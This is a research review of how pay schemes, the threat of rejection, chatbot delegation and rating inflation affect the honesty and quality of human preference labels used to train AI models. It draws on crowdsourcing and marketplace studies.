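But these annotators mostly did not feel that anyone was forcing a view on them, and they found the clients' labels obvious. One annotator in Bulgaria was surprised that anyone would find it hard to tell from a photograph whether a woman was over 65. A reviewer in Argentina recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client corrected her, and then deciding she had been wrong all along. If she believed that, her later labels were sincere, but the dataset would still have moved towards the client's view, and reassuring her about her job would not have changed that.

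Xia (2022), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, interviewed 15 academics who used Mechanical Turk and 17 university ethics board staff. One of the academics, a psychologist, thought that paid participants say what they believe the buyer wants because they need the buyer's approval to get paid. This is a reasonable guess from someone with experience of the platform, but no annotator confirmed it.

An experiment would be more convincing, but the closest one measured how workers reacted to being rejected. Edixhoven, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reactions to Rejection in Crowdsourcing through Self-Reflection*, recruited 460 workers on Mechanical Turk and rejected those whose accuracy was too low. Some workers answered questions about their own performance before they learned the result, some afterwards and some not at all. Those who reflected before the rejection felt better about it. Because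 the rejection came after the work was finished, the experiment could not show whether the prospect of rejection changed anyone's answers.

None of these studies randomly varied the risk of rejection and compared the resulting labels, so they don't show how many labels annotators change out of fear. The interviews make it likely that some annotators give the expected answer against their own judgement. They also suggest that more annotators come to share the buyer's view, or never held a different one.

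### The case for rejecting work

If buyers never rejected anything, annotators who clicked at random would earn as much per task as those who read carefully, and more per hour. *Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality* describes workers as weighing the effort they could save now against the future work that a good reputation brings. The threat of rejection is supposed to make them choose effort. One political scientist in Xia's study thought it made participants too attentive. He stopped using the platform partly because participants who knew that he would evaluate their answers paid closer attention to politics than people do in ordinary life.

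Approval rates do seem to reflect work quality. In Kummerfeld's experiment, fewer than a quarter of workers with rates below 99% reached the standard for good work on the harder task. Workers above 99% did better, especially those with thousands of approved tasks. The groups had only about 15 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a similar drop below 99% appeared in the sentiment task. Both tasks had reference answers, and a record of matching those is weaker evidence that a worker will do well at reporting preferences.

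Annotators may rarely have much to fear. Huynh and colleagues looked up 72 buyers on a review site in August 2021 and found that workers had recorded rejections for only ten. Of those ten, three had rejected less than 2% of the work and four had rejected more than 25%. Several of the academics Xia interviewed approved everyone's work, including that of people they knew had cheated, because arguing was not worth the time. One of them objected that approval rates would become meaningless if all researchers did this.

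A lenient buyer should give annotators little reason to misreport. In the earlier model, when the buyer reviewed only one label in ten, an annotator gained ten cents by switching instead of a dollar. But an annotator may not know that a buyer is lenient. The buyer behind the 75,000 rejections had looked very lenient until the day of the rejections. Academics' behavior on Mechanical Turk is also weak evidence about AI vendors, which may review a much larger share of the work.

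The largest study on the other side, *Behavior in cheating paradigms is linked to overall approval rates of crowdworkers* (Schild, Lilleholt and Zettler, 2021), combined four studies of honesty with 5,183 participants from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. Participants did tasks in which they could lie for money without anyone catching them individually. In the coin-flip version, they flip a coin in private and earn more if they report the winning side. Out of 100 people, about 50 should win. If 60 say they did, about 10 of the 50 losers lied, which suggests that around a fifth of the group would lie given the chance.

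Workers with lower approval rates were more likely to be dishonest, even among those whose rates were above the cut-offs that buyers commonly use. A buyer could reasonably conclude that rejections tend to fall on people who deserve them, and that a strict cut-off keeps out some cheats.

However, the finding compares different people, while the argument about fear concerns what the same person would do if the threat were larger or smaller. Dishonest people may get more rejections because they submit worse work, or people who have lost pay to unfair rejections may feel entitled to take some back in a coin-flip game. Either explanation would produce the correlation, so it doesn't show whether the threat of rejection makes an otherwise honest annotator hide her opinion.

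The result is somewhat reassuring, because someone who turns down easy money in a coin-flip game may also be willing to risk a rejection to give an honest label, although it is easier to deceive oneself about a close comparison than about a coin flip. But buyers who select by approval rate will exclude many of the people who cheat at coin flips while keeping those who have learned to agree with their reviewers.

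## How the form of pay changes the answers

Every pay scheme rewards some ways of working more than others, even for an annotator whose work is never rejected. Suppose a comparison pays $1 and takes five minutes to do properly. If she skims each one in two minutes, her income rises from $12 an hour to $30. If the buyer pays her $12 an hour instead, she earns the same whether she reads closely, skims or does no work.

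Buyers add bonuses and penalties to encourage careful rating. An accuracy bonus rewards an annotator for matching an answer the buyer already holds. Where there is no known answer, as with preferences, the buyer can instead reward her for agreeing with other annotators, but this can pay her more for choosing an answer she doesn't prefer. Suppose she earns 50 cents for matching one other annotator picked at random, and she prefers B but expects 70% of the others to choose A. Clicking A earns her an average of 35 cents, and clicking B earns her 15. Replacing the bonus with a 50-cent penalty for a mismatch would leave the same 20-cent gap.

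| Form of pay | What raises her income | Bad label it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per task | Finishing sooner | Careless: a quick guess |
| Hourly pay | Staying on the clock | Careless: attention drifts |
| Bonus for accuracy | Matching the buyer's answer | Strategic, on questions of taste: what the buyer seems to like |
| Bonus for agreement | Matching other annotators | Strategic: the answer she expects most people to give |
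| Penalty for a mismatch | Avoiding unusual answers | Strategic: the safe answer, or no answer if she can skip |

Pay can affect how many tasks an annotator does, how hard she works on each one, and whether she reports the judgement she reached. Nearly all the experiments are about the first two. Researchers usually score the answers against a key, and an annotator who knows the right answer to a factual question rarely gains by hiding it. A higher score therefore mostly reflects effort, and is weak evidence of whether the same scheme would keep annotators honest about matters of opinion.

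### By the task, by the hour or by the mark

Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, compared three ways of paying people on Mechanical Turk to look for planets. Workers saw graphs of a star's brightness and drew a box around any dip that a passing planet might have caused. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained simulated planets, so the researchers could check the boxes. Pay never depended on whether a box was right. After a pilot, the researchers set the rates so that the 356 workers in the main experiment would earn roughly the same per hour whether they got 3.31 cents a graph, 1.97 cents a box or 8 cents a minute.

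| Form of pay | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Share of boxes that were right | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66% | 45% |
| Per box | 28 | 1.90 | 64% | 49% |
| Per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71% | 50% |

The workers paid per graph hurried and missed more planets. Those paid per minute were idle about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the other groups, but this explains only part of the difference in speed. Excluding idle time, they still spent around ten seconds longer on each graph.

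Workers paid per box drew 41% more boxes than those paid per minute but did not find a larger share of the dips overall, although they did comparatively well on the hardest graphs. In the pilot, which paid 4.5 cents per box, some made over $30 an hour. So the form of pay changed people's answers as well as their speed. It is harder to say whether they were misreporting. Mao and colleagues suggested beforehand that someone paid per box might subconsciously "see" more planets without being overtly dishonest. Her labels would then be sincere, but her errors would tend to increase her pay.

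A plain preference comparison doesn't have this problem, since annotators earn the same whether they choose A or B. It could easily arise in tasks that accompany comparisons, for example if a buyer paid annotators for each factual error they flagged in an answer.

Piece rates have a better record in some other trades. Mao and colleagues cite the economist Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, an American company that fits car windscreens. Safelite became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen, though it also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work. Customers also come back when a badly fitted windscreen leaks, whereas an annotator can skim a comparison without anyone finding out.

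### Does more money buy more care?

An experiment that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published in 2009 led many researchers to think that higher pay does not improve the quality of people's work. Mason and Watts jumbled traffic-camera images taken two seconds apart and paid people to put them back in order. People who were paid more sorted more sets of images but did not sort them any better. Mason and Watts suggested that higher pay also raised people's idea of what the work was worth, so those who got more felt no better rewarded than those who got less.

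They also compared payment for each piece of work with a quota, under which workers were paid only after finishing a bundle. The quota produced better work for less money. Another large online experiment, *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, found that performance pay strongly increased the quantity of work. That increase is only partly useful to a buyer of labels, because the same people may just be answering more questions with the same level of care.

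Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay could improve quality too. They inserted 20 typos into an article of 500 to 700 words and offered 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to proofread it. They then told some workers that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did, and others that they would get it if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. Both groups found about 1.3 more typos on average than workers without a bonus. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging 97 cents a worker instead of $1.50.

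Surprisingly, an unconditional dollar made people read more carefully. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers on Mechanical Turk never fully believe that pay is unconditional, because the buyer can always reject the work. So they promised half the workers that their work would be accepted if they found at least one typo, and made sure there was one near the top of the article. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it.

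This experiment is close to the one missing from the research on fear of rejection, because it assigned the threat at random. Removing the threat made people work less hard, which supports buyers who say they need it. But the task gave workers no reason to misreport, since anyone who spotted a typo could only gain by pointing it out. The result therefore can't show how the same threat affects someone who holds an unpopular opinion.

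Ho and colleagues turned their explanation into a formula. The worker chooses the quality of work that gives her the largest value of:

p × P(base) + b × P(bonus) − cost of effort

Here p is the basic fee, b is the bonus, and the probabilities are her own guesses about what work of that quality will earn. If she isn't sure what the buyer will accept, a higher fee gives her more to lose and she tries harder. This may also explain why earlier experiments, whose tasks were easy or came with instructions that made the required standard clear, found no effect of pay on quality.

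In preference work, "quality" in this formula means whatever the annotator believes the buyer rewards. Raising p or b will make her read more carefully if she thinks careful reading is rewarded, and follow her reviewer's taste more closely if she thinks that is rewarded.

### When a bonus works

The size of the bonus matters. Ho and colleagues found that a 5-cent bonus on top of 50 cents made little or no difference to the proofreading, while each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. A tiny bonus may even make performance worse. In an older experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, which Ho and colleagues describe, students offered a very small reward for each correct answer to IQ questions did worse than students offered nothing.

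Buyers have more freedom in setting the threshold. Setting it at 25% of the typos found by others worked about as well as setting it at 75%. At 100% the benefit was no longer clear, possibly because some workers decided they had no chance and gave up.

The bonus also has to reward something that effort can improve. When workers had to say whether pairs of pictures were identical, a conditional dollar bonus produced better work than the same dollar paid unconditionally. But bonuses made almost no difference to copying handwriting, which workers already did with 95% accuracy. They also didn't help with transcribing heavily accented speech. Workers got only about 75% of those words right, which left plenty of room for improvement. But spending longer was not associated with better transcripts, since people could either make out a word or not.

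Comparing two chatbot answers combines these tasks. An annotator can look up whether the pasta answer is right about salt, and paying her to be right about it could well be worth the money. Reading an answer a third time probably won't change her mind about whether it sounds patronising, so a bonus can do little by making her try harder, but it can still change what she reports.

### Fourteen schemes on one task

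Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) made the widest comparison of incentives for this kind of work in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*. They tested 14 social and financial schemes on Mechanical Turk workers doing content analysis, which involves reading material and answering questions about it. The questions had validated answers, so the researchers could check the workers' accuracy. Workers did better than chance overall, with large differences between easy and difficult questions. Workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States under every scheme.

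Most of the schemes had weak effects. The two exceptions offered money and made workers think about how their peers would answer. One penalised workers whose answers disagreed with other people's. The other was the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule under which people predict others' answers as well as give their own.

As Ho and colleagues point out, the financial incentives in the study were very small, with a bonus of 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents. Four of the schemes tied pay directly to performance. They differed in whether the researchers described the money as a reward or a punishment, and in whether they measured performance by accuracy or by agreement. Of these, only the punishment for disagreement gave results clearly different from those of the control group. The sums were similar, so the money alone can't explain why that scheme worked and a bonus for accuracy did not.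 With 14 schemes tested, one or two could also appear to work by chance, though it would be quite a coincidence if both involved peers.

A plausible explanation is that imagining other readers makes a worker look at the question again. If the question is whether a web page mentions a price, the best guess is that careful people will give the correct answer, so thinking about peers leads a worker to the same answer as thinking about the page.

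This fails for preferences, where the best guess about other people's answers is the popular one. Suppose an annotator notices the mistake about salt and expects most others to miss it. A penalty for disagreement then costs her money if she chooses the answer without the mistake. So the scheme that worked best of the four performance-based ones on content analysis could do the most damage on preference data, and a buyer could not have predicted this from its earlier success. A flat fee at least gives her no reason to misreport. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, most players on constant pay told the truth, although honest reporting took them no extra effort.

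### What is known about pay for preference data

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often left out what the annotators earned, along with details such as their training and how well they agreed. Comparisons of pay schemes on preference data are even harder to find than pay information, so a company choosing a scheme for its annotators has to extrapolate from studies of other tasks, such as finding typos or planets.

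Some of the papers that do state a wage leave the incentive unclear. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study of subjective text annotation, is typical. It gives the rate as $12 an hour on Prolific, and the researchers raised the pay if they had underestimated how long the work would take. This protects slow workers from very low pay. But Prolific pays a fixed sum for a completed study, so a worker who has accepted one earns more per hour by finishing sooner. Researchers may therefore think of this as hourly pay when annotators have the incentives of pay per task.

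Fixed pay can also be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. The researchers paid all 41 crowdworkers but had to discard the answers of 23, mostly because of inattention and poor quality. This raised the price of 100 usable examples from a nominal $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate. At least on small projects, recruiting people who care about the task may be better value than designing incentives for people who don't.

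Time limits bring back much of the pressure to skim that hourly pay removes. The GlobalLogic rater whose limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 gained nothing by finishing early, but she could get into trouble for finishing late. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, two 500-word answers take four minutes to read, so the new limit cut the time left for checking facts from 26 minutes to 11. The pressure is greatest on long, difficult answers, where checking matters most. A daily quota has a similar effect, because until the annotator has met it, every quick label helps her keep her job.

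### Letting a chatbot choose

An annotator who wants to save effort can now paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better instead of guessing. If she copies its choice without forming a view, her label is careless, but it reflects the chatbot's preferences rather than chance. Every annotator who uses that chatbot this way will add the same preferences to the dataset.

Some contractors who train AI companies' models use AI to do the work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke in September to three people who worked on OpenAI's models through outside firms, on projects that can include more than 10,000 contractors. One called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another shared what appeared to be their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. This person said they had needed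 a little boost in a job that gave them no joy. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published the number of dismissals.

Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and work that comes back very quickly, according to Cox. An internal document tells them not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and not to tell annotators what made them suspicious. Apart from speed, these signs appear only in written text, not in a click on A or B. An annotator who lets a chatbot choose, waits a few minutes and then writes the justification herself would therefore be very hard to catch.

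The best measurement of how common AI-assisted submissions are comes from academic research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this rate did not rise noticeably over the period. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

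About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and a similar share involved something subjective, such as an attitude or a preference. So people ask ChatGPT for opinions that a researcher wanted from them. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure, but most also used other AI services that the researchers could not see, which could lower it.

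AI use looks much more common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a summer 2025 survey of 250 people about drones and privacy that recorded their typing and pasting. The researchers suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They looked only at written answers and could not confirm their suspicions, so these figures don't show how many people would delegate a simple choice. But every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so that cut-off did not keep AI users out.

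Many buyers don't seem to know what is in their own data. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The most experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed them, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. Of the 44, 39% had rejected such work and 30% had taken no action. Nine of the 155 researchers who completed the survey admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

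The effect of delegation on a reward model depends on what share of the labels the chatbot supplies and which responses it picks. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and the chatbot always picks B. If the chatbot supplies 1% of the labels, A's lead under the Bradley–Terry formula falls only from 0.85 points to 0.81. If it supplies 30%, the lead disappears. Going by Prolific's average, the first case is more likely. But because a few workers do most of the delegating, a project with a small team could get much closer to the second if it happened to hire some of them.

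Pay has so far done little to discourage workers on Prolific from using AI. Buyers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for the rest. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 cases in which workers used AI despite clear instructions not to, and the workers were paid in all of them. AI use was also more common on better-paid tasks, even after accounting for how long the tasks took. Contractors on OpenAI's projects risk their jobs, which should be a stronger deterrent, but there are no comparable figures for them.

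Asking workers not to use AI may help a little. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers not to use it, and none appeared to, but so few appeared to use it without the request that this could be chance. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they got worse data.

Bonuses could make the problem worse. Chatbots already pass the usual attention and comprehension checks, arguably more reliably than people do, so an annotator may well raise her chance of an accuracy bonus by using one. If the bonus rewards agreement, two annotators who consult the same chatbot will usually give the same rating and both earn it, while an annotator who reads the answers and judges them herself will sometimes miss it.

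## Rating inflation and pressure between people who rate each other

An annotator who compares two chatbot answers is judging text, but the reviewer who checks her work is also judging a person, who may lose pay or work if the verdict is bad. Economists have studied how this affects ratings in online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale or a job. On several of these sites, average ratings have risen towards the top of the scale. Part of this rise is *rating inflation*, an increase in ratings without a matching increase in quality.

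The most detailed evidence comes from Filippas, Horton and Golden's *Reputation Inflation* (2019), which follows a large online freelance market over about a decade. Employers there hire people for jobs such as programming, design and data entry, and rate them when the job ends.

### Why people avoid giving bad ratings

One reason for rating inflation is fear of retaliation. eBay used to let sellers answer a buyer's complaint with a negative rating of the buyer. After it stopped them, ratings became more informative and buyers more satisfied, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite in a 2020 version of their paper. On the freelance market, neither side could see its rating until both had submitted theirs or 14 days had passed, so a worker couldn't retaliate with a bad rating. He could still complain, bad-mouth the employer or refuse to work for her again. In a survey by the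 platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

Raters may also be reluctant to harm even someone they will never hear from again. Nikhil Garg, who has run experiments on rating scales, told Stanford Engineering that people want to be positive about someone who has just welcomed them into their home or car.

Finally, the norm may be that any score below the top one counts as a complaint. In Chicago in early 2017, nearly 90% of trips on Uber's standard service received five stars. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a plan to require riders to explain any lower rating. A rider who gives four stars for a decent trip may therefore be reporting a problem without meaning to.

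Raters who follow this norm can be sincere. If everyone takes five stars to mean that nothing went wrong, a rider who gives five stars after an ordinary trip has reported her judgement accurately. She would be misreporting it if her driver ran a red light and she gave five stars to spare him trouble. The average rating looks the same in both cases, so many top scores are poor evidence that raters are hiding anything.

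### A model of how ratings rise

Filippas and colleagues built a model in which a bad rating harms the worker and some of that harm comes back to the employer. Suppose good work is worth $100 to an employer and bad work is worth nothing. Half the workers are strong and do good work 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and do good work 20% of the time. Employers know only whether a worker's latest rating was good or bad, and they pay what they expect his work to be worth.

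If every employer rates honestly, a worker with a good rating has an 80% chance of being strong and earns $68 on his next job. A worker with a bad rating has a 20% chance of being strong and earns $32, so a bad rating costs him $36.

An employer who has just received bad work gets some satisfaction from telling the truth, worth b to her. She also feels a fraction c of the worker's loss, through guilt or because he makes her life difficult. She gives him a good rating anyway if:

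b ≤ c × the worker's loss

If a bad rating would cost the other person $36 and the rater feels 30% of that loss, giving it costs her the equivalent of $10.80. This is more than the $9 that honesty is worth to her, so she gives a good rating.

When other employers do the same, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of good work. A bad rating is still equally strong evidence of bad work, because nobody in the model gives good work a bad rating, so a worker who has one still earns $32. But if every worker got a good rating regardless of his work, employers would learn nothing from it and would pay $50, so a bad rating would cost a worker only $18.

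In this version, lying is partly self-limiting. If all employers felt as this one does, they would end up hiding a fifth of their bad experiences. A bad rating would then cost the worker $30, and 30% of that is $9, which is what honesty is worth to the employers. Good ratings would rise from 50% of the total to 60% and stay there. But if honesty were worth less than $5.40 to them, they would hide every bad experience, and all ratings would be good.

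Filippas and colleagues also argue, outside the model, that ratings keep rising because a two-star rating does a worker more harm as high ratings spread, which makes employers even more reluctant to give it. In the model, however, the harm from a bad rating shrinks as lying spreads. Their argument is plausible, but the two-rating model doesn't demonstrate it, because the argument needs a longer scale, on which a middling rating can become a bad one. For example, a four is unremarkable if a third of workers have five stars, but if 85% do, it puts a worker in the bottom 15%, and an employer who was only mildly disappointed has a reason to round up.

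### How much of the rise was inflation?

Between the start of 2007 and May 2016, the average rating on the freelance market rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Almost half of the rise in the average happened in 2007. Ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues could get data, including a home-rental site and a competing freelance market.

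Some of the rise in ratings may reflect real improvement, either in the workers or in how well the platform matched them with employers. To separate this from lower standards, the researchers used the comments that employers wrote alongside their stars. They trained a program on comments from the earliest quarter of their data to predict how many stars went with each comment, then ran it on later comments. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the program predicted only 4.25 for the later comments based on the early standard. By this measure, 67.7% of the rise came from lower standards. When they trained the program on a larger set of comments from a few years later, the figure was 56.6%.

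They also looked for identical sentences in comments from 2008 and 2015. Employers who wrote "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Across 7,300 pairs of matching sentences, ratings rose by 0.11 stars, about 52% of the overall rise between those years.

In a 2017 version of the paper, Filippas and colleagues attributed "at least 35-45%" of the increase to lower standards. In the abstract of the version published in 2022, which Lewis (2022) reprinted in *In Demand*, they wrote "much of the observed increase" and gave no percentage. The estimates range from about a third to two-thirds, depending on the version and method.

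The researchers treat their later figures as lower bounds because comments can inflate too. One employer called a piece of work "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the method can also overstate inflation. Many employers write "good job" whether they are pleased or delighted. If more of them became delighted, the stars would rise while the comments barely changed, and the method would count the difference as inflation. The comparison of identical sentences has the same weakness. It is therefore safer to say that a substantial part of the rise was inflation than that more than half was.

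Inflated ratings can still be informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, despite biased ratings. When nearly everyone gets top marks, a few bad ones are very informative. Inflated ratings are less useful for judging someone who has had only two or three jobs.

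### When private ratings became public

A change to the platform gave better evidence of what employers were thinking. In April 2013 it started also asking them whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project, and told them that neither the worker nor other employers would see the answer.

When asked privately whether they would hire the worker again, about 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less during the same period. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave the worker at least four stars in public. Almost no employers publicly criticised a worker they were privately happy with.

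From June 2014, the platform asked employers to give their private answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly. Better work can't easily explain the rise in public scores, because employers were privately becoming less satisfied.

In March 2015, the platform started to publish the private scores. To protect employers, it showed only each worker's average and updated it after every five new scores, so workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. The private scores then began to rise, while the tone of the written comments stayed about the same. If employers had feared only retaliation, they should have kept scoring as before.

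Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers don't want to harm a worker's prospects. They also mention that once the scores mattered, workers may have started telling employers so, and some employers may have felt pressured to help. Grouping scores in batches of five protects an employer from a worker who reads them afterwards, but not from one who asks for a ten before the job is over.

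The effect was fairly small at first. Relative to the comments, scores rose by an average of 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, or about 8% of a standard deviation. In the researchers' preferred estimate, this consisted of an immediate jump of 0.07 points and a further rise of 0.011 points a month. In the 2019 version, Filippas and colleagues projected that at this pace the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years. The projection assumes a constant rate of increase, but their model and the history of the public ratings both suggest that the rise would slow.

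Anonymity may not be enough to stop a vendor's reviewers from inflating ratings. A reviewer who knows that her rating affects a colleague's access to work has a reason to be generous even if he will never find out that she gave it.

### Boomerang

On most marketplaces, raters suffer some of the harm from a bad rating they give and almost none from an undeserved good one. If an employer gives a careless worker five stars, the harm falls on the next employer who hires him. In *Boomerang*, Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) designed a rating system to change this and built it into Daemo, an experimental crowdsourcing platform.

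Under Boomerang, when a buyer gives a worker a top rating, that worker can see the buyer's next tasks before other workers do. A buyer who inflates a poor worker's rating is therefore likely to get more poor work. Workers also rate buyers, and the system puts tasks from the buyers they rated highly at the top of their list.

To test Boomerang, the researchers recruited 35 buyers and randomly assigned them to use either it or ordinary ratings. Each buyer looked at the results of three tasks, including summarising a video, and rated seven workers per task on a three-point scale. Each buyer then privately picked the best of three workers, ten times over, and the researchers checked how well the ratings predicted these choices.

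| Average per buyer | Ordinary ratings | Boomerang |
|---|---|---|
| Top ratings, out of 21 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Middle ratings | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Lowest ratings | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Private choices predicted, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

Random guessing would correctly predict 3.3 out of ten choices. Ordinary ratings did only slightly better, which shows how little a buyer reveals by giving top marks to almost three-quarters of workers. Boomerang ratings did clearly better but still missed more than half.

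A second experiment tested how workers rate buyers. On Mechanical Turk, 42 workers did two tasks for each of seven buyers and rated the buyers. The workers expected a timed second round with many more tasks, so those using Boomerang had a reason to move good buyers up their list. The Boomerang group's ratings predicted 5.6 of their ten private choices, compared with 4.5 in the other group. The number of top ratings fell only from 3.5 to 3.0 out of seven, so the ratings became more informative without becoming much harsher.

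The incentive may not explain all of the difference, because the two groups also saw different labels. Buyers with ordinary ratings could click "I like this". For buyers using Boomerang, the top rating meant giving the worker early access so that he would do a lot of their work. A buyer can like a worker's summary of a video without wanting him to do most of her tasks. Buyers also learned from the Boomerang label what a top rating meant, and this alone might have made them more selective.

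Gaikwad and colleagues applied the same idea to rejections by showing each worker how often a buyer rejected people with ratings similar to the worker's own. A buyer who rejects good work would then drive away good workers, and one who accepts everything might attract careless ones. For a test with 12 buyers, the researchers agreed beforehand on the right decision for each submission. Buyers who knew that workers would see their rejection rates made the right decision on 78% of submissions, compared with 66% for the others.

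They then gave 40 workers 15 minutes to earn as much as possible from tasks whose buyers had randomly assigned rejection rates. Of the 180 tasks the workers completed, 75% were for buyers who supposedly rejected no more than 3% of work. This fits the survey evidence that workers avoid buyers who reject a lot.

All of these groups are small. With 12 buyers, one or two unusual people could account for much of the difference in accuracy. The statistical test also treated the 180 tasks as independent, although the same 40 people did them all. None of the participants had a long-term stake in Daemo. Gaikwad and colleagues reasonably think this made Boomerang look weaker than it would in regular use, but they also note that some of the effect may have come from novelty.

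A vendor could try something similar with its reviewers by sending each one more work from the annotators she rated highly. This might make her more candid if she cares about quality and has time to check it. But if the vendor pays her for each item she reviews, she may prefer annotators whose work she can approve quickly. Her ratings would then honestly reflect whose work she wants to see again, but not quite the quality of that work.

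### Other remedies

Airbnb tried to reduce retaliation by hiding each side's review until the other had submitted theirs. In an experiment by Andrey Fradkin and others, this change lowered the number of five-star ratings only slightly. Filippas and colleagues cite the drop as 1.5 percentage points in the 2019 version of their paper and 1.2% in the 2020 version. Retaliation through reviews therefore seems to explain only a small part of Airbnb's high ratings.

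Garg and Ramesh Johari tested different rating scales on a freelancing platform, comparing numbers with several sets of phrases, including adjectives and comparisons with an average freelancer. Clients were more sceptical when they rated with words, according to Stanford Engineering. It reports that customers often don't know what four or five stars mean and take a high number to mean acceptable. Calling a mediocre freelancer "phenomenal" is also a more obvious lie than giving him five stars.

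This remedy is easy to apply, and annotation guidelines often do something like it by describing each point on a scale. Its effect may wear off, though. In the 2020 version of their paper, Filippas and colleagues expect changes such as a higher top score to help only for a while, since raters still don't want to harm anyone. Employers may start to use "phenomenal" more freely if they learn that clients ignore everyone rated below it.

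*Crowd Guilds*, a 2017 study by Mark Whiting and colleagues, is closer to a review chain because the people who rate each other do the same kind of work. Crowd workers assessed their peers without either side knowing who the other was. In a two-week field experiment, the resulting reputations matched the workers' measured quality more closely than reputations from the usual arrangement did. Hiding the worker's name from the reviewer probably makes a harsh review feel less personal. A small vendor may find it hard to keep reviews anonymous, since people who work together every day learn to recognise each other's writing.

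### Why comparisons should resist inflation

Most of this pressure should disappear when an annotator compares two anonymous answers from a model, since she isn't rating a person. Her ratings also can't drift towards a top score, because she has to prefer one answer to the other, as under a strict grading curve. The US Army uses a milder curve for its officers, allowing senior raters to give the "most qualified" mark to no more than half of those they rate.

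General leniency also cancels out when an annotator chooses between two answers. Suppose she privately thinks one deserves a 3 and the other a 4. If leniency raises both by a point, she still prefers the second by the same amount, so the reward model learns the same thing from her choice.

Other distortions don't cancel, because a comparison removes a shift in ratings only if it affects both answers equally. If annotators favour long answers, they will still favour the long one when comparing it with a short one. The survey *Biases in online reputation systems* distinguishes errors that shift the average rating from random noise, and points out that more reviews reduce the noise but can make some shifts in the average worse.

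These conclusions follow from how comparisons work, and direct experiments on preference data are lacking. A milder version of the problem may also arise when a buyer asks how strongly the annotator prefers her choice, because "slightly better" is easier to defend than "much better". An annotator who always picks the cautious option would understate the gaps between answers but preserve their order.

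### When annotators give scores

Some buyers of preference data ask for scores instead of choices, and scores can inflate even when a low one would harm nobody the rater knows. Filippas and colleagues expected ratings of products to inflate less than ratings of people, because giving a film one star harms nobody the viewer has met. But Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, found signs of inflation in over five million English-language wine reviews from Vivino, an online marketplace. Average ratings rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the ratings that a program predicted from the reviews' text stayed roughly flat.

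Janssen and Ribar found that expert reviewers' ratings rose by 0.20 stars and everyone else's by 0.15, although they had expected the experts to hold their standards steady. Hiring knowledgeable annotators may therefore not prevent drift. However, the study defined experts by measures such as their number of followers on a wine app, so these reviewers may not have been trained tasters.

The wine data include only the 100 most recent reviews of each wine, so the reviews from 2014 must come disproportionately from wines that few people review. Popular wines tend to get higher ratings, which could explain part of the rise. Predictions from text are also as imprecise here as they were for freelancers. Still, wine ratings rose by only 0.19 stars in six years, compared with 1.1 stars in nine years on the freelance market, which fits the idea that raters are more generous when a person is involved.

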